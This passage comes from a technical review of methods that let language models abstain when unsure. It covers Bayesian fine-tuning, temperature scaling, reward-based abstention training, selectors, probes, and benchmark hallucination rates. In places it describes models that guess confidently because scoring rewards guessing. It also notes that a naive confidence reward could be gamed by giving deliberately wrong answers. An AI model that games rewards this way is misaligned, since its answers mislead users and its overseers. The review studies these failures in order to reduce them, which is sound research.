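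Laplace-LoRA was the least predictable method. With 10,234 Winogrande questions, it tied for the best calibration. On ARC-Challenge, with the same base model, its calibration error was 0.429, against 0.079 for ordinary fine-tuning. Since it answered 88% of those questions correctly, overconfidence could account for at most 0.12 of the 0.429, and the rest must come from confidence that was far too low. With a threshold fixed in advance, such as Chow's, the system would have withheld many correct answers.

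The case for Bayesian methods is strongest where the base model knows little and training data are scarce. MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, had 1,465 training questions, and ordinary fine-tuning left the 8-billion-parameter vision model at 51% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.439. ScalaBL, a Bayesian method, reached 58% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.153. Temperature scaling gave a lower calibration error, 0.097, but left accuracy at 51% because it doesn't improve a model's answers.

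Samplawski and colleagues saw another clear benefit when they used uncertainty to choose which questions to label next. They started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added the ten on which the model was most uncertain, as measured by mutual information for the Bayesian methods. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended up assigning more probability to the right answers than ordinary fine-tuning did. A team could similarly have experts answer the declined questions on which its system's samples disagree most.

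### Why temperature scaling looks better in one study than in another

The studies measured different things, which explains much of the conflict between their results. Samplawski and colleagues report accuracy, calibration error and two scores for the quality of probabilities, but not coverage at a given risk. Coverage at a given risk depends on the order of the confidence scores, which temperature scaling cannot change when there are only two answer options.

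Suppose the model's raw scores for the two options are $a$ and $b$. After dividing by a temperature $T$, its confidence in the better one is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|a-b|/T}}$$

This rises with the gap $|a-b|$ at any temperature, so temperature scaling does not change how questions rank. On NLVR2, temperature scaling cut the calibration error of BEiT-3 large from 0.041 to 0.012 but left coverage unchanged at 41.1%. The variational model had a higher calibration error than the scaled model, 0.029, but its coverage was 49.2%. On Winogrande with 160 training questions, temperature scaling halved the calibration error but did not change which answers a system should withhold.

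*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, reports the same pattern. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, a sign of heavy overconfidence, and temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the trade-off between risk and coverage. The unscaled confidence ranking was already useful, since passing the less confident half of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's decisions to people could cut its error rate on the rest from 13.6% to 4.4%.

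With more than two options, temperature can change the ranking of questions by confidence, though not necessarily for the better. Suppose two questions have four options each. On the first, the top option leads all three others by 4 points of raw score, and on the second it leads one rival by 2 and the others by 20. At a temperature of 1, the confidences are 0.95 and 0.88. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.71 and 0.73, so the second question ranks higher.

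Vector scaling has more freedom because it corrects each answer separately. On VQAv2, it raised the ordinary BEiT-3 large from 32.2% to 34.5% coverage at a 1% limit, about half of the variational gain, with one pass per question. Combining vector scaling with variational training gave 37.8% coverage. Vector scaling also removed the variational models' lead in calibration for BEiT-3, where both rescaled ordinary models were slightly better calibrated. Wieczorek and colleagues write that variational training gives a lower calibration error than vector scaling, but their figures support this only for ViLT.

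The same reasoning casts doubt on a robustness test in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images and measured the entropy of the model's wrong answers. This entropy stayed low after ordinary fine-tuning and rose with most Bayesian methods, which they count in favour of those methods. But temperature scaling did about as well, and because these were yes-or-no questions, it did so by raising the entropy of right and wrong answers together. High entropy on errors helps a system abstain only if entropy on correct answers is lower, and the test didn't compare the two.

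BLoB may improve the ranking on text questions, but the evidence is weak. With 640 Winogrande questions, its Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, was 0.341, compared with 0.366 for temperature scaling. A lower Brier score can reflect better separation of right answers from wrong ones, but it can also reflect better calibration or higher accuracy, and BLoB was one point more accurate. Measuring coverage at 1% risk directly would be a better test.

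The choice of method therefore depends on how the abstention threshold is set. If the threshold is a stated probability and labelled questions are available, temperature scaling provides most of the benefit of a posterior. If the goal is to answer as many questions as possible while keeping errors to 1%, temperature scaling may not help, and the alternatives are a trained selector, an ensemble or variational training.

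### Model size

These models are all far smaller than current assistants. BERT and BEiT-3 have well under a billion weights, Chen's audio model has 3 billion, and the largest model in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* has 14 billion. Lin and colleagues tested Bayesian-LoRA on competition mathematics with models of 14 and 30 billion weights, though the larger one uses only about 3 billion for each token. On the 14-billion-weight model, their method had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling, Laplace and BLoB. They too measured calibration but not coverage.

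The trends within these studies suggest that larger models gain less. On OpenBookQA, the calibration error of ordinary fine-tuning fell from 0.209 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.046 for the largest, and BLoB's advantage fell from 0.157 to 0.021. In the visual study, variational training added 9.1 points of coverage at a 1% limit for ViLT, 6.1 for BEiT-3 base and 4.9 for BEiT-3 large. Extending either trend to a model many times larger would be a guess. Larger models also leave less room for improvement on easy questions, and the results might differ on questions these models often get wrong.

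The answer format matters as much as the size. Except in the mathematics test and parts of the credal comparison, the models chose from a fixed list of answers, so one pass gave a probability for every option. Most questions people ask an assistant need a free-form answer, which Chen names as the next thing to study.

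## Assistants trained or prompted to abstain

As far as is publicly known, no large commercial assistant uses a posterior over its weights. Developers can still get an "I don't know" from a single set of weights by prompting the model to state its confidence, rewarding it during training for abstaining when it would have been wrong, or adding a selector that evaluates each answer before the user sees it.

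### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, a base model learns to imitate text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong.

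A system could still avoid wrong answers to those questions by declining them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this in the second stage, when they turn the base model into an assistant and tune it to do well on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, on 100 questions where its best guess has a 20% chance of being right, a model would score 20 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining.

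"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its grading scale suggests that an honest abstention could score below a passable answer with invented details. Several of the ten use a language model as the grader, which may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

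They propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This reverses Chow's rule by deriving the penalty from the threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula).

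When the penalty for wrong answers is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the penalty is unstated, a high one favors models that abstain often and a low one favors models that rarely abstain, so developers would keep arguing about the right value. Kalai and colleagues also want these penalties added to the established benchmarks, because a developer judged on ten accuracy tests and one hallucination test still gains by training a model to guess.

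OpenAI's blog post about the paper used results from two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to illustrate the problem. The last column adds a score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini ranks first on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. Even with this mild penalty, a model that declined every question would have scored higher than both.

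### Whether a stated penalty changes behaviour

Terven and colleagues tested something close to this argument in an early phase of their work on Qwen3-14B. They trained some copies of the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and other copies with a reward that penalised errors according to a threshold given in the prompt. They then scored both on new questions with the penalty applied. The copies trained with the penalty averaged 0.034 points per question on TriviaQA and −0.037 on NQ-Open, while the others averaged −0.133 and −0.347. Rewarding guesses made the model guess too much, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, but on NQ-Open even the copies trained with the penalty scored below the 0 they would have got by always abstaining.

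Stating the threshold without training the model did little. When Terven and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-14B a threshold and the option to reply "IDK", it still answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. An operator therefore can't expect much from adding a sentence about penalties to a prompt, at least with a model of this size. The result doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, because their proposed reform of tests would work by changing what developers train for.

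A deeper objection is that a penalty for wrong answers encourages abstention but does not give the model a good estimate of its own chance of being right, which it needs to decide when to abstain.

### Confidence stated in words

The easiest confidence estimate to get is one the model writes down, such as "I am 80% sure". This requires no access to weights or token probabilities, so it works with any commercial assistant. Terven and colleagues report that Xiong and colleagues found such statements often overconfident, and that different ways of asking for them helped unevenly. Stephanie Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning can do better, by teaching a model to express useful probabilities in words.

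Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded replies more likely, can also teach this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer, and set the reward to

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected penalty from the squared term is

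$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. With a 70% chance of being right, a model that says 70% expects to lose 0.21 points and one that says 100% expects to lose 0.30. The $y$ in front matters too. Without it, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, say it was 0% confident and lose nothing. With it, an honest model's expected reward is $p^2$, so it still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

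When a model is trained to state its confidence as a number, the operator can choose the threshold for abstaining once the system is in use. Training a model to say "I don't know" instead builds the decision to abstain into the weights.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

One early method, R-Tuning, uses ordinary supervised examples. Its developers ask the model many training questions, identify those that seem beyond its knowledge, and fine-tune it to express uncertainty on them. The labels are based on the model's answers before fine-tuning, so they go out of date as training changes what it can answer.

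TruthRL, a more recent method, uses reinforcement learning instead. It gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tried to make TruthRL models bolder or more cautious by changing the reward for abstaining to −0.5 or 0.5. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who developed DALorRA.)

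An ideal model would have abstained much more often as the reward for abstaining rose. Answering with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p-1$, so the three rewards for abstaining correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Qwen3-8B, however, answered 79%, 78% and 77% of TriviaQA questions. Across three models and three sets of questions, coverage (the share of questions answered) varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations, and a higher reward for abstaining didn't always lead to more abstention. An operator who needs fewer errors therefore can't reliably get them by retraining with a different reward.

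Part of the difficulty comes from how these methods compute the learning signal. Terven and colleagues had their model write several replies to a question, then compared each reply's reward with the average reward of the others. A right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the requested threshold. Suppose all four replies in a group give an answer and one is right. At a threshold of 0.65, the right answer earns 0.35 and the others earn −0.65, a difference of 1. At 0.85, they earn 0.15 and −0.85, and the difference is still 1. The threshold cancels out, so the model learns nothing from such a group about how harmful an error is.

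The cancellation stops once at least one reply abstains. In a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and one "IDK", the abstention scores 0.32 points above the average of the other three replies at a threshold of 0.65, and 0.52 points above it at 0.85. A model that almost never abstains at the start of training rarely produces such a group. The narrow range of answer rates may also have other causes. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Che and colleagues that traces it to learning signals that fade during training.

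Terven and colleagues tested four versions of this training, each with three random seeds. They varied how many replies they compared, whether the model saw each question with one threshold or three, and whether the reward followed the requested threshold. All three changes helped on average, but the sign of the effect differed between seeds, and every 99% interval included zero. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only two percentage points. This happened even in the version whose reward ignored that threshold, so the wording of the prompt may have caused most of the drop.

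### A selector over a fixed model

In the same study, Terven and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate judge. The original Qwen3-14B wrote four answers to each of 2,000 training questions, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter on these 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was right, given only the question and the answer. They used another 500 questions to convert its score into a calibrated probability.

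They compared this selector with P(True), which needs no training. P(True) prompts the original model to judge whether a proposed answer is true, then compares the scores of the tokens "True" and "False". The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Points follow the scheme above, so a system that never answers gets zero.

| | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among those | Points per question | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among those | Points per question |
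|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

The selector does better because it ranks the answers better. On TriviaQA its ROC AUC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True). When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to rescale the P(True) score, the result didn't improve, so the adapter must have learned something about questions and answers that the original score didn't reflect.

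The results differed greatly between the two thresholds, which the averages don't show. At 0.65, both filters answered about 40% of TriviaQA questions, but 16% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23% of P(True)'s. At 0.85, P(True) let through only two answers out of 2,000, both right, while the selector answered 21% of the questions and got 11% of those wrong. The selector's coverage roughly halved when the operator asked for more caution, whereas the coverage of the models trained to abstain hardly changed.

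On NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than always abstaining at both thresholds. At 0.65, a system must be wrong on fewer than 35% of its answers to score better than always abstaining, and the selector was wrong on 46%. At 0.85, the limit is 15%, and it was wrong on 34%. Terven and colleagues had set its probabilities using TriviaQA questions and used the selector unchanged on NQ-Open.

Automatic marking makes some of these figures too pessimistic. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies with the help of ChatGPT and found 40 that were right in substance but that the marking program had counted as wrong. Correcting those labels left the selector's lead on TriviaQA almost unchanged. Training the selector took under 40 minutes per run, compared with about two hours for each reinforcement-learning run, though the two used different training budgets. These results cover one model family and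 short questions.

### Better answers or better abstention?

A model that has been through abstention training often makes fewer errors than the model it started from. That improvement has two possible sources, because training can teach a model to answer more questions correctly as well as to decline the right ones. Zhang and colleagues separate them by comparing systems at the same coverage, $c$. The error rate among the answers is then

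$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

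If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, a filter that declines 30 questions, including 24 of those 40, leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, or 23%. If a trained model also declines 30 questions, 24 of them correctly, but has learned to answer four more of the remaining questions correctly, it makes 12 errors, or 17%. The lower error rate makes the trained model look better at abstaining than the filter, although the improvement comes entirely from its more accurate answers.

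Zhang and colleagues found something similar for TruthRL. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. A filter based on semantic entropy, applied to the untrained model, reached 84.6%. A weaker filter, based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, reached only 59.5%, so a comparison with that filter alone would have made abstention training look much better at choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL's remaining advantage, about five percentage points, came from better answers.

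The formula can misclassify abstentions. If training teaches a model the answer to a question but the model still declines to answer, the formula counts this as a good abstention, because the original model would have been wrong.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test, which they call TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They trained the models purely for accuracy, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then added a filter. The table shows the average share of wrong answers over the nine combinations, with the filters set to the same coverage as the trained method in each row. The probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method, designed to avoid the narrow range of answer rates.

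| Abstention training | Its error rate | Original model with semantic entropy | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on a model with no additional training, which is a poor result for methods built for this purpose. TruthRL is a serious competitor to TAPS. Averaged over TruthRL's three reward settings, TAPS with a probe made 1.5 percentage points fewer errors, but the whole advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. TAPS was ahead by 5.1 points on that model and slightly behind on the other two, by 0.3 points on average. The two methods seem about equal in accuracy, and TAPS seems preferable because an operator can still move its threshold after training.

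The result also slightly weakens Kalai and colleagues' argument. The accuracy training in TAPS gives "I don't know" the same penalty as a wrong answer, the kind of scoring they blame for hallucination. This scoring did no harm here because something outside the model selected which answers to show, but rewarding guesses is dangerous when users see every guess.

Accuracy training can still damage the signals that a filter relies on. It raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every case, but with Llama 3.1 8B it often made token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. A team that updates its model should therefore refit or at least retest its filter.

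None of these systems is close to a 1% error limit. They have 7 to 8 billion weights and answer from memory, and even for the best average in the table, one answer in five is wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The model should mention uncertainty that ought to affect what the user does, using everyday language rather than percentages unless the user asks for percentages.

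This ranking is consistent with the idea that a wrong answer is worse than none, but it doesn't determine when a model should abstain. For example, if a hedged right answer earns 0.8 points, a hedged wrong answer could lose either 0.2 or 7.2 points and the ranking would be the same. With a loss of 0.2, the model should answer whenever it is more than 20% sure. With a loss of 7.2, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

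Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should express calibrated uncertainty, acknowledging when it doesn't know something and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. The document also treats needless caution as harmful and objects to deliberately vague answers given only to avoid controversy. It, too, leaves the weighing of errors against missing answers to judgment.

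### How often current assistants are wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall that penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, with no penalty for declining to answer. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is effective reliability with $c=1$, multiplied by 100. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

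The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% means that it gave wrong answers to 11% of those questions, not that 11% of its answers were wrong.

We can work out the more useful shares from the published scores if we ignore partly right answers. Fable 5.1 is right on 68% and has a net score of 46, so it is wrong on about 22%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, if $x$ is the percentage right, the percentage wrong is $0.11(100-x)$. The difference between them is 54, so $x\approx58.6$.

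| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given | Score, $c=1$ | Score, $c=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 7% | 54 | 17 |

Fable 5.1 does better than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer, meaning its harm divided by the benefit of a right answer, is below about 0.54. Answering is better than abstaining for Fable 5.1 until the penalty reaches about 3, and for Gemini 4 Carbon until it reaches about 13. The election office's penalty is 99, so neither model should answer such questions from memory there without a further filter.

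These scores describe each model at the answer rate its developer chose. For the reason Zhang and colleagues give, they can't show which model is better at recognising its own errors. To match Gemini 4 Carbon, a filter on Fable 5.1 would have to withhold about 27 of its 90 answers, including at least 17 of the 22 wrong ones. If a filter can do that, an operator would do as well with Fable 5.1 and could choose a higher answer rate for less risky uses.

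Two newer models have since overtaken Fable 5.1 on accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. That ranking counts right answers and does not account for errors.

A model can become more accurate and also guess more often. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also answered more often when it didn't know, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, compared with 63.6%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two models' net scores were level. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 14 points lower than Fable 5. The Decoder describes a similar change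 in Claude Opus 5, which answered more often when uncertain and had a hallucination rate of 50%. Version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

People often use assistants with web search, which AA-Omniscience doesn't measure. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test of three-turn conversations about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still produced false or unsupported information in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. The models are now several versions old, so the rates are probably out of date, but the results show which kinds of error remain with search. On research questions, search cut the share of references that didn't exist from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims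 that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so many claims still cited a real source that didn't support them.

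## Confident errors that the filter lets through

A confidence filter doesn't catch wrong answers that score above its threshold. Some of these errors happen by chance, and an error limit allows for them. Others have causes that a team can look for in advance. All the posterior samples may share a mistake, the questions may change, or a question may have no right answer. A low average error rate may also hide a group with many errors, and a single score may cover a reply that makes many claims.

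### Mistakes that every sample shares

A posterior shows how much doubt the data leave about the weights, assuming that the data are sound and that some setting of the weights is right. If the training text repeats a falsehood, more of that text makes the posterior more certain of it. For example, a model might have one unknown, the share of passages that date the railway's arrival in Tartu to 1877 instead of 1876. With a uniform prior and ten passages, nine of which say 1877, the posterior has a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With 1,000 passages, 900 of which say 1877, the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Nearly all posterior samples now give the wrong year a probability of about 0.90, so mutual information is close to zero. The 900 passages may all be copies of one mistaken encyclopaedia entry, but the model counts them as 900 separate observations.

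The model's form can cause the same failure even when the data are sound. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example with two candidates, a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Suppose the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least four. The posterior then gives one candidate a probability of more than 99%, although both are equally wrong. The system predicts the next toss with about 80% confidence and is right half the time.

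Statisticians call such a model misspecified. *DEUP* (2021), which proposes a different way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, notes that the spread of the posterior doesn't reflect misspecification, so a learner that relies on it alone can be confidently wrong. In the experiments of *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021), epistemic uncertainty vanished on familiar inputs even though the models could not represent the true distribution. According to *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022), ensembles have the same problem because the variance between their members doesn't include misspecification.

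Large networks are flexible enough to avoid some of these errors, but then many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) suggests that even the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated in this case, and that it is still unclear how much approximate methods differ from it.

A Laplace approximation covers only the region around a single solution. Suppose half the posterior probability lies around a solution that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, and half around another that gives it 0.05. The correct average is 0.50, but a narrow Gaussian around the first solution gives a value close to 0.95. An ensemble might catch this error, but not the wrong date for the railway, because all its members learned that date from the same text.

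*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) holds that every model is misspecified and recommends tempering, which changes the weight of the data relative to the prior. In the coin example, halving the weight of the data turns odds of 256 to 1 into 16 to 1. This usually only delays the false certainty, because a longer run of tosses would bring it back.

Evidence from outside the model is a better remedy. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even on the questions where a model's own samples showed the least uncertainty, disagreement with other models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first was uncertain, so they skipped these errors.

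A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. (This is not the Kim group that tested hedges on readers.) When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If a second model failed on half of the questions that the first got wrong, and the two agreed on 60% of those shared failures, it would repeat 30% of the first model's wrong answers and differ on the other 70%. It would also differ from some of the first model's right answers.

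Shared errors can also corrupt the labels used to set the threshold. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. If a language model marks the calibration set, some confident errors will count as correct answers, and the certified error rate will be too low. Human markers should mark at least a random sample of the high-scoring answers.

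### When the questions change

Kamath and colleagues showed in 2020 that the same confidence score can correspond to a different error rate when the kind of question changes. This is why a certified error limit no longer holds after such a change. Among answers with a MaxProb of 0.6, their model was wrong about 20% of the time on the kind of question it was trained on and about 55% of the time on unfamiliar kinds.

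Their separate classifier worked better when its training questions included some from outside SQuAD, even if these came from a different source than the test questions. With this mix, the system could answer 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 53.7% when the classifier was trained on SQuAD alone. Averaging over 30 dropout passes did slightly better, at 57.5%, and combining the two methods reached 60.0%. But using the variance across the passes as the score allowed only 24.5%, about half of what MaxProb achieved.

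In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with two Qwen3 models that choose from a list of options. They used fixed-sequence testing to certify thresholds for a 10% error limit, then changed the task. Some changes were drastic, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, and others only reordered or reworded the options. They tested each model 27 times, across nine changed settings and three training runs. The percentages in the table are averages over the settings.

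| Score and threshold | 0.6B model: tests over the limit | Answered | Wrong | 4B model: tests over the limit | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 16.0% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 24.5% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% |
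| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 of 27 | 32.8% | 5.8% | 2 of 27 | 52.7% | 3.8% |

The learned score combines the highest probability, its lead over the second option, the entropy and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues suspect that it does better because a threshold on the highest probability alone doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. The last row uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar tasks and one certified on two unfamiliar tasks. The researchers found this rule while analysing their results, so it still needs a fresh test. The conformal sets were not designed to limit selective risk.

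For some changes, no threshold is strict enough. On the bank messages and on a set of financial news topics, the smaller model was wrong in 30% to 60% of the 5% of answers it was most confident about.

Trained probes, which earlier looked like a good alternative to Bayesian methods, can become much worse at ranking answers when the questions differ from their training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and scored each by how well it ranked answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a simple probe scored 0.63 when its training data matched the test, 0.46 when trained on a mix of other datasets, and 0.26 when trained on one other question-answering dataset. The plain probability of the answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57. On long answers, the same probe's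 score fell from 0.32 with matching training data to between 0.03 and 0.12 with other training data, and the plain probability was no better than chance.

Stacey and colleagues found that the internal activations still contained information about correctness after the change, but were related to it differently. A probe can even learn the wrong direction. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that for some simple features, probes trained on different sources sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results for small changes. Probes transferred reasonably well between datasets in the same domain, but not consistently to a new domain. A team that wants to use a probe or selector should first compare it with plain probability on questions from a source it has never seen.

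Operators can also watch for changes without labeling new questions. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of answers in each window of 50 decisions with the usual mix. This caught 95% to 99% of changes in how often each answer was the correct one, which detectors based on confidence or the model's internal representations missed. Those changes did not reduce accuracy in their tests, so an alarm justifies labeling some new questions but doesn't prove that errors have increased.

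### Questions that have no right answer

A confidence score measures how likely an answer is relative to the other possible answers, so it can be high even when all of them are wrong. Kamath and colleagues tried to use low confidence to find unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Their classifier scored 54.0% and MaxProb 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that treats every question the same way.

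*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask for a personal opinion. Others concern recent events, leave out necessary facts or don't make clear what the user wants. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

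Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion weights made almost no difference. Training models to reason before answering made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. It fell even on maths and science questions that lacked necessary information because the researchers had deleted it, and the models often invented what was missing. Allowing more reasoning made answers to solvable problems more accurate but generally did not improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it.

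The reasoning often included doubts, but the model still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that reasoning models could recognise unsolvable problems, although they did not abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards favour definite answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without many needless abstentions.

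These models are now old, and newer results on reasoning are mixed. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often with it. Models also abstained more readily on invented artworks and papers than on real but little-known ones, so a test built only from invented names would make a system look safer than it is.

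The format of a question also affects whether a model abstains. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models with an "Unknown" option abstained on 34.5% of true-or-false questions but on at most 7.4% of four-option questions. The researchers then removed that option and repeated the true-or-false questions on which the format seemed to have caused the abstention. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the models could evidently answer some of these questions without guessing.

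Giving a model an explicit way to reject the question seems to work better than relying on low confidence. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right answer from the list of options, their full system abstained on only about 40% of questions with either model. With the larger model, the rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs. In a separate test, they offered "none of the above", and half the requests fit none of the other options. Before any fine-tuning, accuracy was only four to five points lower than on familiar tasks. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

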